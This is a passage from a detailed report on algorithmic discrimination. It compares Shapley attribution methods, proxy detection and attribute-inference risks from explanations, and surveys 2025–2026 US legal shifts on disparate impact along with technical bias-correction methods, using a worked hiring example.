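In the conditional version, revealing that she is in B lowers the expected score by 0.096, to 0.554, because most members of B live in the south. Revealing her neighbourhood then lowers it by another 0.024. If the neighbourhood is revealed first, it lowers the expected score by the full 0.12, and revealing the group changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −0.048 for the group and −0.072 for the neighbourhood.

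The table also shows the same calculation for the first model, which uses the group, with the neighbourhood listed as an input it ignores.

| Model | Version | Group | Neighbourhood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the group | Interventional | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Uses only the group | Conditional | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Uses only the neighbourhood | Interventional | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
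| Uses only the neighbourhood | Conditional | −0.048 | −0.072 | −0.12 |

The interventional version measures how the model responds to an input, so it correctly identifies which input each model uses. The conditional version measures how much an input helps predict the score. It shows that the second model's scores are related to the group, but it makes the two models look fairly similar. It can also give two people different explanations when the model treats them identically. An A applicant and a B applicant who both live in the north each score 0.77, but the conditional attribution for the group is +0.048 for one and −0.048 for the other.

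In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used a health survey of 25,535 participants to predict whether people would die within five years, with a model that did not include body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, the interventional version gave it no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. They suggest that the conditional version could therefore help detect a model that depends indirectly on a protected characteristic its developers excluded.

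Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for people who have been refused a loan. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by interventional and by conditional attribution. They then set the inputs to their averages one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable for this kind of model, because an input's interventional attribution is exactly the change in the prediction when that input is set to its average. But the result does show that an applicant who follows a conditional explanation may try to improve something the model does not use.

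Researchers still disagree about which version is better in general, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer it for risk management because the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can make the attributions for highly correlated inputs implausibly large. The conditional version is also harder to calculate because, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out, it requires estimating how all the inputs depend on one another. Chen and colleagues note that the original SHAP method was defined conditionally but in practice uses interventional values as an approximation. A lender that reports only that it used SHAP has therefore not made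 clear which version it used.

### Why attributions do not settle whether there was discrimination

A group attribution of zero in the interventional version shows that the second model does not use the group. But with the cutoff at 0.6, it still passes 90% of A and 10% of B. The −0.048 in the conditional version shows that members of B tend to score lower, but not whether the company has a good reason for this. Suppose the input were a driving licence instead of a neighbourhood, the job involved driving, and 90% of A and 10% of B had a licence. If the scores were the same, every number in the table would be the same too, even though the company would have a much better defence.

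The group's attribution can be zero in both versions even when pass rates differ greatly between groups. The following scores are adapted from a mathematical example in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023). Half of one group score 0.40 and half 0.60, while half of a second group score 0.30 and half 0.70. The model bases these scores on a single permitted input and ignores the group, so the group's interventional attribution is zero. Both groups average 0.50, so knowing someone's group does not change the expected score, and the conditional attribution is also zero. Yet with a cutoff of 0.65, half of the second group pass and nobody in the first group does.

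Mougan and colleagues therefore recommend examining the attributions for all the other inputs together. They train a second model, called an "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict people's protected characteristic from these attributions. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the original model treats the groups differently. In the example above, the permitted input's attribution is always ±0.10 in one group and ±0.20 in the other, so the inspector could identify everyone's group correctly.

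This test can also detect biases that cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the inspector, describes a model that favours a group through one input and penalises it through another. The group's overall results look fair, although the model uses different reasons for its members than for other people.

However, a model fails this test if there is any gap between the groups' scores, even a justified one. Mougan and colleagues prove that any model that meets their standard of equal treatment gives both groups the same distribution of scores. A model that uses driving licences would therefore fail just as one that uses neighbourhood does. Ferrara equates equal treatment in this sense with the absence of disparate treatment, but disparate treatment requires intent, which an employer that checks licences for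 a driving job may not have.

### A logical definition of a proxy

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic instead of averages to find an abductive explanation, a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision regardless of everything else about them. Their algorithm starts with all the facts and removes them one at a time. If the decision could change without a fact, the algorithm puts that fact back.

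Earlier work defined a decision as biased if changing only the protected characteristic would reverse it. A decision is biased in this sense exactly when every minimal explanation of it includes the characteristic. Sonna and Grastien argue that this definition misses proxies, so they add background knowledge about which combinations of facts occur among real people.

Sonna and Grastien demonstrate the method on a simplified German credit dataset with ten yes-or-no inputs. In these data, no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car. An applicant they call Yahya is rated a good credit risk, and the explanation consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his wish to buy a car and his being single. It doesn't mention sex, but only men can fit it, so they count it as proxy discrimination in his favour. Neither buying a car nor being single reveals his sex on its own,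 so an auditor who checked the inputs one by one could miss this.

Sonna and Grastien then ask, separately, whether an equally suitable woman would also have been approved. They look for a matching explanation that keeps the facts unrelated to sex (age, savings and loan length) and replaces the others with facts that fit women. They find one for women who are not single, and it also leads to a good rating. They therefore judge the decision about Yahya to be biased but fair. They add that a fair decision may sometimes have to rely on a protected characteristic or its proxies, because the same ability can show up differently in different groups.

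Their framework also exposes a weakness in the usual test for bias, which changes only a person's sex or race. They prove that if a proxy exists, two models can make identical decisions about every real person, yet only one counts as biased under this older definition. The models differ only in how they would treat people who do not exist. This dataset, for example, contains no single women borrowing for a car. Interventional Shapley values have the same problem because they also depend on how a model scores impossible combinations of traits.

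The background knowledge has to be correct, though, and here it only describes a small dataset. Single women do buy cars, and the appendix discusses another applicant, Hawa, whose recorded inputs describe one who is doing so. The definition also covers only proxies that reveal the characteristic with certainty. In the hiring example, living in the south is enough to explain a rejection, but 50 members of A live there too. Sonna and Grastien's definition would therefore not count the neighbourhood as a proxy, although it identifies the group correctly 90% of the time. The judgment of fairness also depends on which facts about men and women are treated as equivalent, which someone has to decide before applying the logic.

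### Inferring a person's race or sex

The inspector is useful to an auditor because attributions can reveal which group people belong to. For the same reason, someone who obtains another person's explanation may be able to infer that person's race or sex. If the explanation is "group: −0.15", the reader can be certain that the person is not in A, because every member of A gets +0.15.

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, were the first to test how well protected characteristics can be inferred from attributions. They used four public datasets, covering incomes in the US census, criminal defendants in Florida, law students and credit card customers. For each dataset they trained a neural network and explained its predictions with four attribution methods. They then trained a second model to infer race and sex from the explanations, using people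 whose race and sex they knew, and tested it on other people.

Duddu and Boutet measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of guesses of a given group that are right with the share of that group's members that are found. A perfect score is 1. When race and sex were among the original model's inputs, the average F1 score was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. When the model had never received either, the scores were still 0.83 and 0.77. They attribute this to other inputs that act as proxies for race and sex.

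It may be possible to guess someone's race or sex without any explanation, so a comparison is needed to tell how much the explanations add. Duddu and Boutet report F1 scores for guesses based only on the model's predictions, and conclude that explanations reveal more. Their figures support this when race and sex were inputs to the model, because guesses from predictions alone scored lower, averaging about 0.85 for race and 0.79 for sex. But when the model had not received race and sex, guesses from predictions alone averaged 0.83 and 0.79, about the same as guesses from explanations. The experiment therefore shows that leaving out race and sex does not keep them private, but gives little evidence that explanations are the cause.

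An F1 score can also be high when the guesses are poor. On the law school data without sex as an input, guesses made with three of the four attribution methods identified at least 90% of the people in the larger category, but only about 55% of the guesses that someone belonged to it were correct. If that category made up 55% of the students, putting everyone in it would have produced an F1 score of 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.70 reached with the best of the four methods.

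Duddu and Boutet also argue that the original model must have memorised private information, because race and sex had very low correlations with the other inputs. This does not follow, since inputs that each correlate weakly with race or sex can together predict it well.

Later studies have recovered other information from explanations. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including four studies that try to reconstruct a person's inputs or characteristics. In one, Luo and colleagues recovered private inputs from Shapley explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Inputs that mattered more to the model were generally easier to recover, so a protected characteristic may be most exposed when it has a large effect on the decision. In another, Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values for a linear model can reveal the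 inputs without error. Commercial services usually provide approximations, so exact reconstruction is less likely. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that counterfactual explanations can also leak private characteristics.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing such results with what someone could infer from the sizes of the groups, from proxies and from the predictions alone. In the hiring example, a clerk who reads "neighbourhood: −0.12" can guess that the applicant is in B and will be right 90% of the time. But the clerk could guess equally well from the applicant's address or score of 0.53, so the explanation adds nothing. It would matter more if someone had only the explanation, for example after finding it where the applicant had posted it online or stealing it from the company's files.

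Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested three defences against Duddu and Boutet's method. They trained models on artificial data that resemble the real records, added noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, or added noise to the finished explanations. In the best case, the defences reduced the risk by 49.47% without harming the model's accuracy or the quality of its explanations.

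Some of the defences reduced accuracy much more. Adding noise during training lowered the census model's accuracy from about 85% to between 74% and 76%. Predicting that everyone earned $50,000 or less would have been as accurate, since this was true of about 76% of the people in the data. Oksuz and colleagues also note that noise during training protects the people in the training data, whereas the person at risk here is usually a new applicant whose explanation someone else has seen.

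Adding noise to the explanations protects new applicants, but it can also make discrimination harder to find. An auditor who uses the inspector looks for the same differences between groups that someone else could use to infer an applicant's race. If the company adds enough noise to hide these differences, the auditor can no longer detect the proxy from the explanations. The company could avoid this by giving auditors the original explanations and everyone else the noisy ones, but applicants would receive less accurate reasons.

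## The case for leaving protected characteristics out

If a feature attribution in the hiring example includes the entry "group: −0.15", the company's obvious remedy is to take group membership out of the model. Many American lawyers think the company should then leave the model alone. In their view, it should not add points for members of B, lower their cutoff or adjust the model until more of them pass, because each of these steps uses the group again. The federal government has moved towards this position since 2025. Supporters often call the principle colour-blindness, although they apply it to sex as well as race.

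### Individuals and groups

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Supporters of blindness stress the word "individual". Suppose the company kept its cutoff of 0.6 for A but lowered it to 0.5 for B. If two applicants from the south both scored 0.53, the one in B would pass and the one in A would fail because of their group. The applicant in A had no part in the managers' discrimination and was even harmed by it, since the low score comes from how the managers treated people in the same neighbourhood.

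Supporters also distinguish a gap that an organisation causes from one that already exists. In the earlier lending example, one group repaid less often because its members earned less and had fewer savings. A bank that asks everyone about income and savings applies one standard to all, and it did not create the difference in wealth. If the law held the bank liable for the gap, the bank would be held responsible for what other people did, and the easiest way to avoid liability would be to treat equally risky borrowers differently.

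On this view, an explanation that names the protected characteristic proves a violation, and the remedy is to stop using that characteristic. An explanation that names the neighbourhood proves nothing by itself, unless someone chose that input to keep B out. Supporters therefore have to accept that some gaps will persist, like the 64% of the score gap that remained in the worked example, and argue that these gaps are not discrimination by the model. This argument is convincing for the bank with accurate records, but much less so for the hiring company, whose applicants were equally qualified and whose own managers produced the gap.

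### The constitutional argument

The fullest official version of this view is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026). The Office, part of the Justice Department, advises the executive branch on the law. Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked whether the law's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office answered that they were not.

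Disparate impact entered US employment law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to specify what each side must prove in disparate impact cases.

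The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which allows the government to treat people differently by race only if it passes "strict scrutiny", the most demanding test courts apply. The government also may not push private employers to do what it may not do itself. Some protected group passes almost every hiring requirement at a different rate from others, so an employer that can lose a lawsuit over the difference alone has a reason to adjust its results by race. The Office concludes that a law creating this pressure is itself government discrimination unless courts confine it narrowly.

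The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them and deny promotions to people who had earned them. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful racial discrimination because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The Office infers that disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to decide by race even when they would not be liable. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *DOJ Says Equal Opportunity Officials Pressured Employers Into Race-Based Discrimination* welcomes the opinion for the same reason and expects employers to decide on merit now.

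Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute this step in a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office has manufactured a conflict with the Constitution and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that its description of the doctrine as a demand for racial proportionality contradicts the text of Title VII. The Office itself quotes a clause under which the law does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

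*Ricci* shows that one employer reacted as the Office fears. To show that many do, the Office relies largely on warnings in earlier Supreme Court opinions that employers might adopt quotas. These are predictions by judges, and the Office gives no figures on how often employers have changed their decisions by race to avoid a claim. But the pressure can matter even without quotas, because an employer might quietly drop a useful test and nobody outside the company would know why.

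### Disparate impact as evidence of intent

The Office wants courts to treat a gap in outcomes between groups as a way of "smoking out" intentional discrimination, rather than abolish disparate impact. It takes this idea from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*. An employer would be liable only if the circumstances gave rise to a strong inference that it meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court had adopted a similar standard for voting rights in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the Office's opinion as a call for the Court to "update" *Griggs* in the same way.

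To fit *Griggs* into this account, the Office of Legal Counsel points out that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. These facts suggest intent, but the Court did not rest its decision on them. It wrote that the "absence of discriminatory intent" did not make such requirements lawful, and that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

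The change would have a large effect on cases about models. A training algorithm has no motives, and the people who deploy a model may not know that it lowers anyone's score. Amazon's developers apparently did not intend to penalise the word "women's", and under the traditional reading of *Griggs*, an applicant would not need to prove that they did. Under the Office's reading, the case would need evidence that someone likely intended to discriminate, perhaps that the company saw an explanation exposing a useless proxy and kept using the proxy.

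### The three requirements

The Office derives three limits on disparate-impact claims and considers all of them necessary to keep Title VII constitutional. They concern job-relatedness, causation and alternatives.

An employer defending a practice would only have to show that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school diplomas are related to the job, and would impose liability only for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. A high school diploma was one of the requirements over which Duke Power lost its case. The hiring company could probably meet this standard too, by saying that people who live in the north have a shorter commute and arrive on time, even though the model learned to use neighbourhood only because managers had turned down members of B.

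This standard would replace much of the 1978 federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection method produces a gap has to validate it, for example with data showing that people who score higher do the job better. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential documentation requirements for this kind of study and calls the result labyrinthine, and employers may well agree. But a model trained on past hiring decisions has learned to predict whom managers would choose, and comparing its predictions with how people later perform is one of the few ways to find out whether those managers chose well.

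To prove causation, a worker would have to identify a particular practice and show that it produced the gap, with supporting facts from the start of the lawsuit. The Office wants to spare employers from defending themselves over disparities with other causes. An explanation could help the worker because it may identify the input responsible. But the gap in the hiring example arises both because the model relies on neighbourhood and because the two groups live apart, so the company could blame the housing pattern, which it did not create.

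The worker would also have to propose an alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's purpose equally well at no greater cost. If people can reasonably disagree about its cost or effectiveness, the employer's judgment prevails. The Office reasons that an employer who rejects an equally good option with a smaller disparity probably wanted the disparity, whereas one who rejects a more expensive option probably wanted to save money.

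The health care algorithm in Obermeyer and colleagues' study shows how the choice between models can depend on their purpose. Title VII does not cover patients, but the same reasoning could apply. Training the model on chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group but made the model somewhat worse at predicting spending. The alternative is better if the purpose is to find the sickest patients, but it fails the test if the purpose is to predict spending, and the Office gives employers wide latitude to define their own goals.

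The rule on alternatives is also in tension with the Office's general principle that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that principle, the hiring company could drop the neighbourhood because it is unrelated to ability, but dropping it to let more members of B pass would be suspect. Yet if the company rejects an equally effective model with a smaller gap, a court may infer that it meant to discriminate. The Office does not explain how an employer could search for such a model without paying attention to race.

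### What the opinion binds

Opinions of the Office guide the executive branch. As Kim and Johnson stress, they do not bind anyone outside it, and courts need not give them special weight. Title VII itself has not changed, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which falls under a separate law and raises fewer constitutional problems, and it still allows workers to use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

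The opinion matters most at the EEOC, which had already changed its enforcement priorities. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that under a June 2026 enforcement plan, the agency will "prioritize" disparate treatment, which it considers inherently more egregious. Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic commissioner, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases. A worker who suspects such a tool of bias will now get less help from the agency with a claim based on the tool's results.

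Some supporters of blindness think the Office conceded too much. Morenoff (2026) argues in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that Title VII never prohibited disparate impact. In early 1964, while the Senate was debating the bill, an Illinois official ruled that Motorola could not use an aptitude test that fewer Black applicants passed. The ruling alarmed senators, and the bill went ahead only after Everett Dirksen negotiated changes, including one that let courts grant relief only against employers who had "intentionally" broken the law. The 1991 amendment is a problem for this argument. The Office, which shares many of Morenoff's premises, accepts that Congress acquiesced in disparate-impact liability by passing the amendment.

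Morenoff also argues that the law forbids employers to record their workers' race. Title VII makes it unlawful to "classify" employees or applicants in a way that would tend to deprive anyone of opportunities because of race or sex. Morenoff reads this as a ban on the annual reports in which US employers tell the EEOC how many people of each race and sex they employ in each type of job. An employer could reply that keeping a tally does not deprive anyone of an opportunity. If Morenoff is right, employers would have to do without this data when auditing their decisions as well as when making them. They would also be barred from asking applicants about race, a step the Commission for Racial Equality recommended after the St George's case.

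### The executive order and the credit rule

The Office's opinion is part of a wider effort that began with Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. In a passage that the Justice Department quotes, the order objects that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination when groups have different outcomes. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that the order directs federal agencies to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order governs what agencies do, but it cannot repeal an act of Congress or a state law.

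The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further than guidance and changed Regulation B, the binding regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact, modelled on *Griggs*. The CFPB published a new rule on April 22, 2026, and since July 21 the regulation has stated that the act contains no such test.

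According to the National Consumer Law Center, the official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. The new rule does not forbid a lender's model from using postcode as an unintended proxy for race. Because the wording includes "advantaging", a lender that chose its inputs to approve more minority applicants could be at risk too. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that for-profit lenders can also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

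The CFPB justifies the change by citing the wording of the act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and does not mention effects. It argues that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the 1977 rule, should not have relied on committee reports as evidence of what Congress intended. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the act on *Griggs*, that regulators of both parties accepted the effects test for almost 50 years, and that Congress amended the act several times without objecting to the test.

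NCLC's claim that *Griggs* interpreted the same words is weaker. "On the basis of" is the Court's own phrase. The Title VII provision at issue says "because of", and it also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims where a law's text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of those who take them. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, says the Court's conservative majority may well find no such language in the credit act.

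Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others, including two companies that help lenders comply with discrimination law, sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. They allege, in a complaint quoted in American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, that the CFPB acknowledges the changes are likely to increase credit discrimination. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

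Lenders are subject to the revised regulation unless a court sets it aside. But courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of the act, and borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and over other loans under some state laws. According to American Banker, many lenders will keep their compliance programmes because claims can cover conduct up to five years old and a later administration may revive them.

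The CFPB did not change lenders' duty to tell applicants why they were refused. A lender may therefore have to disclose in a letter that it relied on an input that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic, yet the applicant has no federal claim under the regulation unless the lender intended the input to work as a proxy. A letter that listed race or sex as a reason would still be evidence of a violation.

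### The claim that correction makes a model untruthful

Federal officials have also begun to describe correcting AI models for gaps between groups as making their outputs false. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 criticises a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* quotes the order's warning that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. The order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its powers override state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

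The FTC (2026) responded with a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners voted 2–0 to put out for comment. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the statement's central premise, that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs". A company that steers its system towards another goal without telling consumers may therefore be deceiving them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the FTC fears that Colorado's law could make a company suppress a correct result to avoid a disparate outcome, and would not accept compliance with that law as a defence.

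The proposal is narrower than a ban on correction. The FTC's text, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), says that steering a system in this way "may deceive consumers", but that a company may be able to avoid this by describing its model's aims truthfully. A vendor might do so by telling employers that it has adjusted its hiring model to reduce gaps between groups. The proposal still uses Colorado's law as an example, although the state revised that law before the FTC published the proposal. The comment period ended on July 31, 2026.

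Critics doubt that the proposal can displace state law. The FTC asserts that a federal regulatory scheme overrides conflicting state laws, but Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds no meaningful argument for this in the statement. *A short primer to President Trump's Executive Order*, by the law firm Kennedys, adds that an executive order does not override state laws by itself. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

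Whether a correction makes an output false depends on what the company corrects. If managers marked capable women down, raising those women's scores makes them more accurate. The federal objection is stronger when the records are accurate. If a bank knows that an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying and reports 80% because of the applicant's group, it has misstated the risk. But the bank could instead keep the 75% estimate and approve the loan under a lower cutoff. This might still be unlawful discrimination against other applicants, or a bad business decision, but it wouldn't make the prediction less accurate.

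## The case for measuring protected characteristics and correcting the model

A company that leaves group membership out of its model may not be able to tell whether the model is still biased. If its files do not record who belongs to A and who belongs to B, it cannot compare their pass rates or see that 90% of one group and 10% of the other live in the north. Many computer scientists and some lawyers therefore think developers should collect data on protected characteristics and use it to find and correct bias. Xiang explains in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that developers need to know who belongs to each group both to measure how a model treats the groups and to correct any difference.

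Developers without data on protected characteristics can also do harm by deleting the wrong input. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulates a model with three inputs, two of which together act as a proxy for group membership. When the researchers deleted one of those two and retrained the model, their measure of discrimination rose from 14.0% to 24.8%. A method that used group membership to adjust one group's data reduced it to 0.0%. The researchers chose the numbers to make this point, so the simulation shows only that the problem can occur.

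### Repairing false records or changing unequal outcomes

Supporters of correction disagree about its purpose. The accuracy version of their case uses the protected characteristic to correct inaccurate records. In an earlier example, managers rated 50 capable men as suitable but only 35 of 50 capable women. If the company records sex and gives past applicants a fair work test, it can find the 15 capable women its managers missed and correct their ratings. If the test had found only 40 capable women, the company would raise the women's total from 35 to 40 and accept the remaining gap, because the ratings would then be accurate.

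To make this repair, the developer needs evidence about how the records came about as well as data on the protected characteristic. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, discuss a Wisconsin case in which the state's Supreme Court allowed separate risk models for male and female defendants, since a single model would overestimate how often women reoffend. But courts may have convicted women less often than men for the same conduct. If so, separate models would copy that leniency, which a single model might partly undo.

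The equality version is that a model should not reproduce an unequal world, even if its training data record that world accurately. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defend this view in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They argue that it matches European discrimination law, which aims to level the playing field as well as to stop present discrimination. They begin with the algorithm that graded students in England after the authorities cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. It used past results at each student's school, so it marked down strong students at schools with weak results. This disproportionately harmed poorer students and those from ethnic minorities.

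After a public outcry, the authorities raised the grades to match teachers' predictions. This corrected a mistake about individual students, as the accuracy version would require, but it did not address the unequal access to good schools and tutoring that had helped to produce the weaker results. A supporter of the equality version would object to carrying that inequality forward even if every predicted grade were correct.

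### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures

Wachter and colleagues sort the many statistical measures of fairness into two groups. They call a measure bias-preserving if a model that predicts every label correctly is certain to satisfy it. A model can satisfy such a measure while reproducing whatever bias the labels contain. They call all other measures bias-transforming.

Equalized odds is a bias-preserving measure. It requires that people with the same label have the same chance of a positive prediction, whichever group they belong to. In the hiring example, all the applicants were equally qualified, but managers hired 400 of the 500 from A and 250 of the 500 from B. A model that copied every decision would satisfy equalized odds perfectly, because in both groups it would pass everyone the managers had hired and nobody they had rejected. It would still pass 80% of A and 50% of B.

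Demographic parity, a bias-transforming measure, requires that the same share of each group get a positive decision. The model that copies the managers fails it by 30 percentage points. Of 20 measures in a 2018 review, Wachter and colleagues classify 13 as bias-preserving.

A bias-preserving measure such as equalized odds can still be useful if the labels are sound. A lender with correct repayment records can use it to check whether a model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one group more often than from another. But checking this on new decisions requires repayment data for rejected applicants, which banks rarely have. Demographic parity requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, so it can be measured without labels.

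Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that demographic parity can do harm. If a bank approves equal shares of applicants from two groups even though one group has lower incomes, some of the new borrowers may be unable to repay and go bankrupt, which would worsen the inequality. As a compromise, they have proposed conditional demographic parity, which compares people who are alike in a chosen attribute, such as salary. A developer might choose an attribute that makes the model look good, so Wachter and colleagues want organisations to publish their choice along with summary statistics.

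Some insurance researchers think fairness measures such as demographic parity and equalized odds can classify a fair price as unfair. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a customer's expected claims depend entirely on one permitted input. The protected characteristic has a correlation of 0.1 with that input and adds nothing to the prediction. An insurer that charges by the input is therefore accurate and uses no proxy, yet fails both measures because its prices vary slightly with the protected characteristic. A competitor with the same pricing rule but a different mix of customers could satisfy demographic parity. Lindholm and colleagues add that the first insurer could satisfy it only by charging everyone the same price.

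That last claim is too strong. The example contains a second permitted input, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic but no effect on expected claims. If the insurer charged according to the first input minus one-ninth of the second, its prices would no longer vary with the protected characteristic. However, customers would pay more or less because of something irrelevant to their expected claims, so a similar objection still applies. Lindholm and colleagues also assume that the correlation is an accident of who buys from this insurer. If the input were income, and past discrimination had lowered one group's income, a supporter of the equality version would object to the accurate price as well.

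### Changing the data, the training or the cutoff

A developer can correct a model before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can replace labels known to be wrong, or keep them and change how much each record counts. Reweighing, one of the corrections compared in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022), does the latter. It gives more weight to outcomes that are rarer in a group than they would be if every group had the same hiring rate. In the hiring example, managers hired 65% of applicants overall, which leads to the following weights.

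| Record | Actual number | Number at a 65% hiring rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 400 | 325 | 0.81 |
| A, rejected | 100 | 175 | 1.75 |
| B, hired | 250 | 325 | 1.30 |
| B, rejected | 250 | 175 | 0.70 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 65% in both the north and the south. A model trained on the weighted records with neighbourhood as its only input therefore scores everyone 0.65. The company needs group membership to calculate the weights, but not to score new applicants.

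During training, the developer can set a limit, such as groups' pass rates being no more than five points apart, and have the algorithm search for the most accurate model within it. The finished model doesn't need group membership as an input. However, a model that must pass more women without using sex will favour traits that are more common among women. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that such methods could count against women who have short hair or can program, since both traits are associated with men.

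After training, the company can leave the model's scores unchanged and set a separate cutoff for each group. A bank might do this so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. This method requires knowing each applicant's group when deciding.

Suppose the hiring company has 650 places and uses the model that is given only the neighbourhood. To pass 65% of each group, it takes the 325 highest-scoring people from A and the same number from B. In A, all 325 come from the north, and none of the 50 southerners passes. In B, all 50 northerners pass, along with 275 of the 450 southerners. This closes the gap between the groups, but the southerners in A still lose out.

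### Averaging the characteristic out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a fourth correction and illustrated it with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. The developer includes the protected characteristic in training so that the model does not attribute its effect to its proxies. When scoring new people, the developer enters the average value of the characteristic for everyone instead of each person's own.

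In the hiring example, training on both group and neighbourhood gives this formula:

score = 0.50 + 0.30 × A + 0 × North

The variable A is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and North is 1 for people who live in the north and 0 for everyone else. North has no weight because the managers hired 80% of group A and 50% of group B wherever they lived. Half of the applicants belong to group A, so the average value of the variable A is 0.5. Using that average in place of each applicant's own value gives every qualified applicant a score of 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.65.

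Neither group nor neighbourhood appears as a reason for this score. Both versions of the Shapley value give them zero, and no counterfactual explanation could include either, because changing them has no effect. All 1,000 applicants pass the cutoff of 0.6. The earlier models could rank these people only because they had learned the managers' bias. This model cannot rank them, so if the company has only 650 places, it would have to draw lots or learn more about the applicants.

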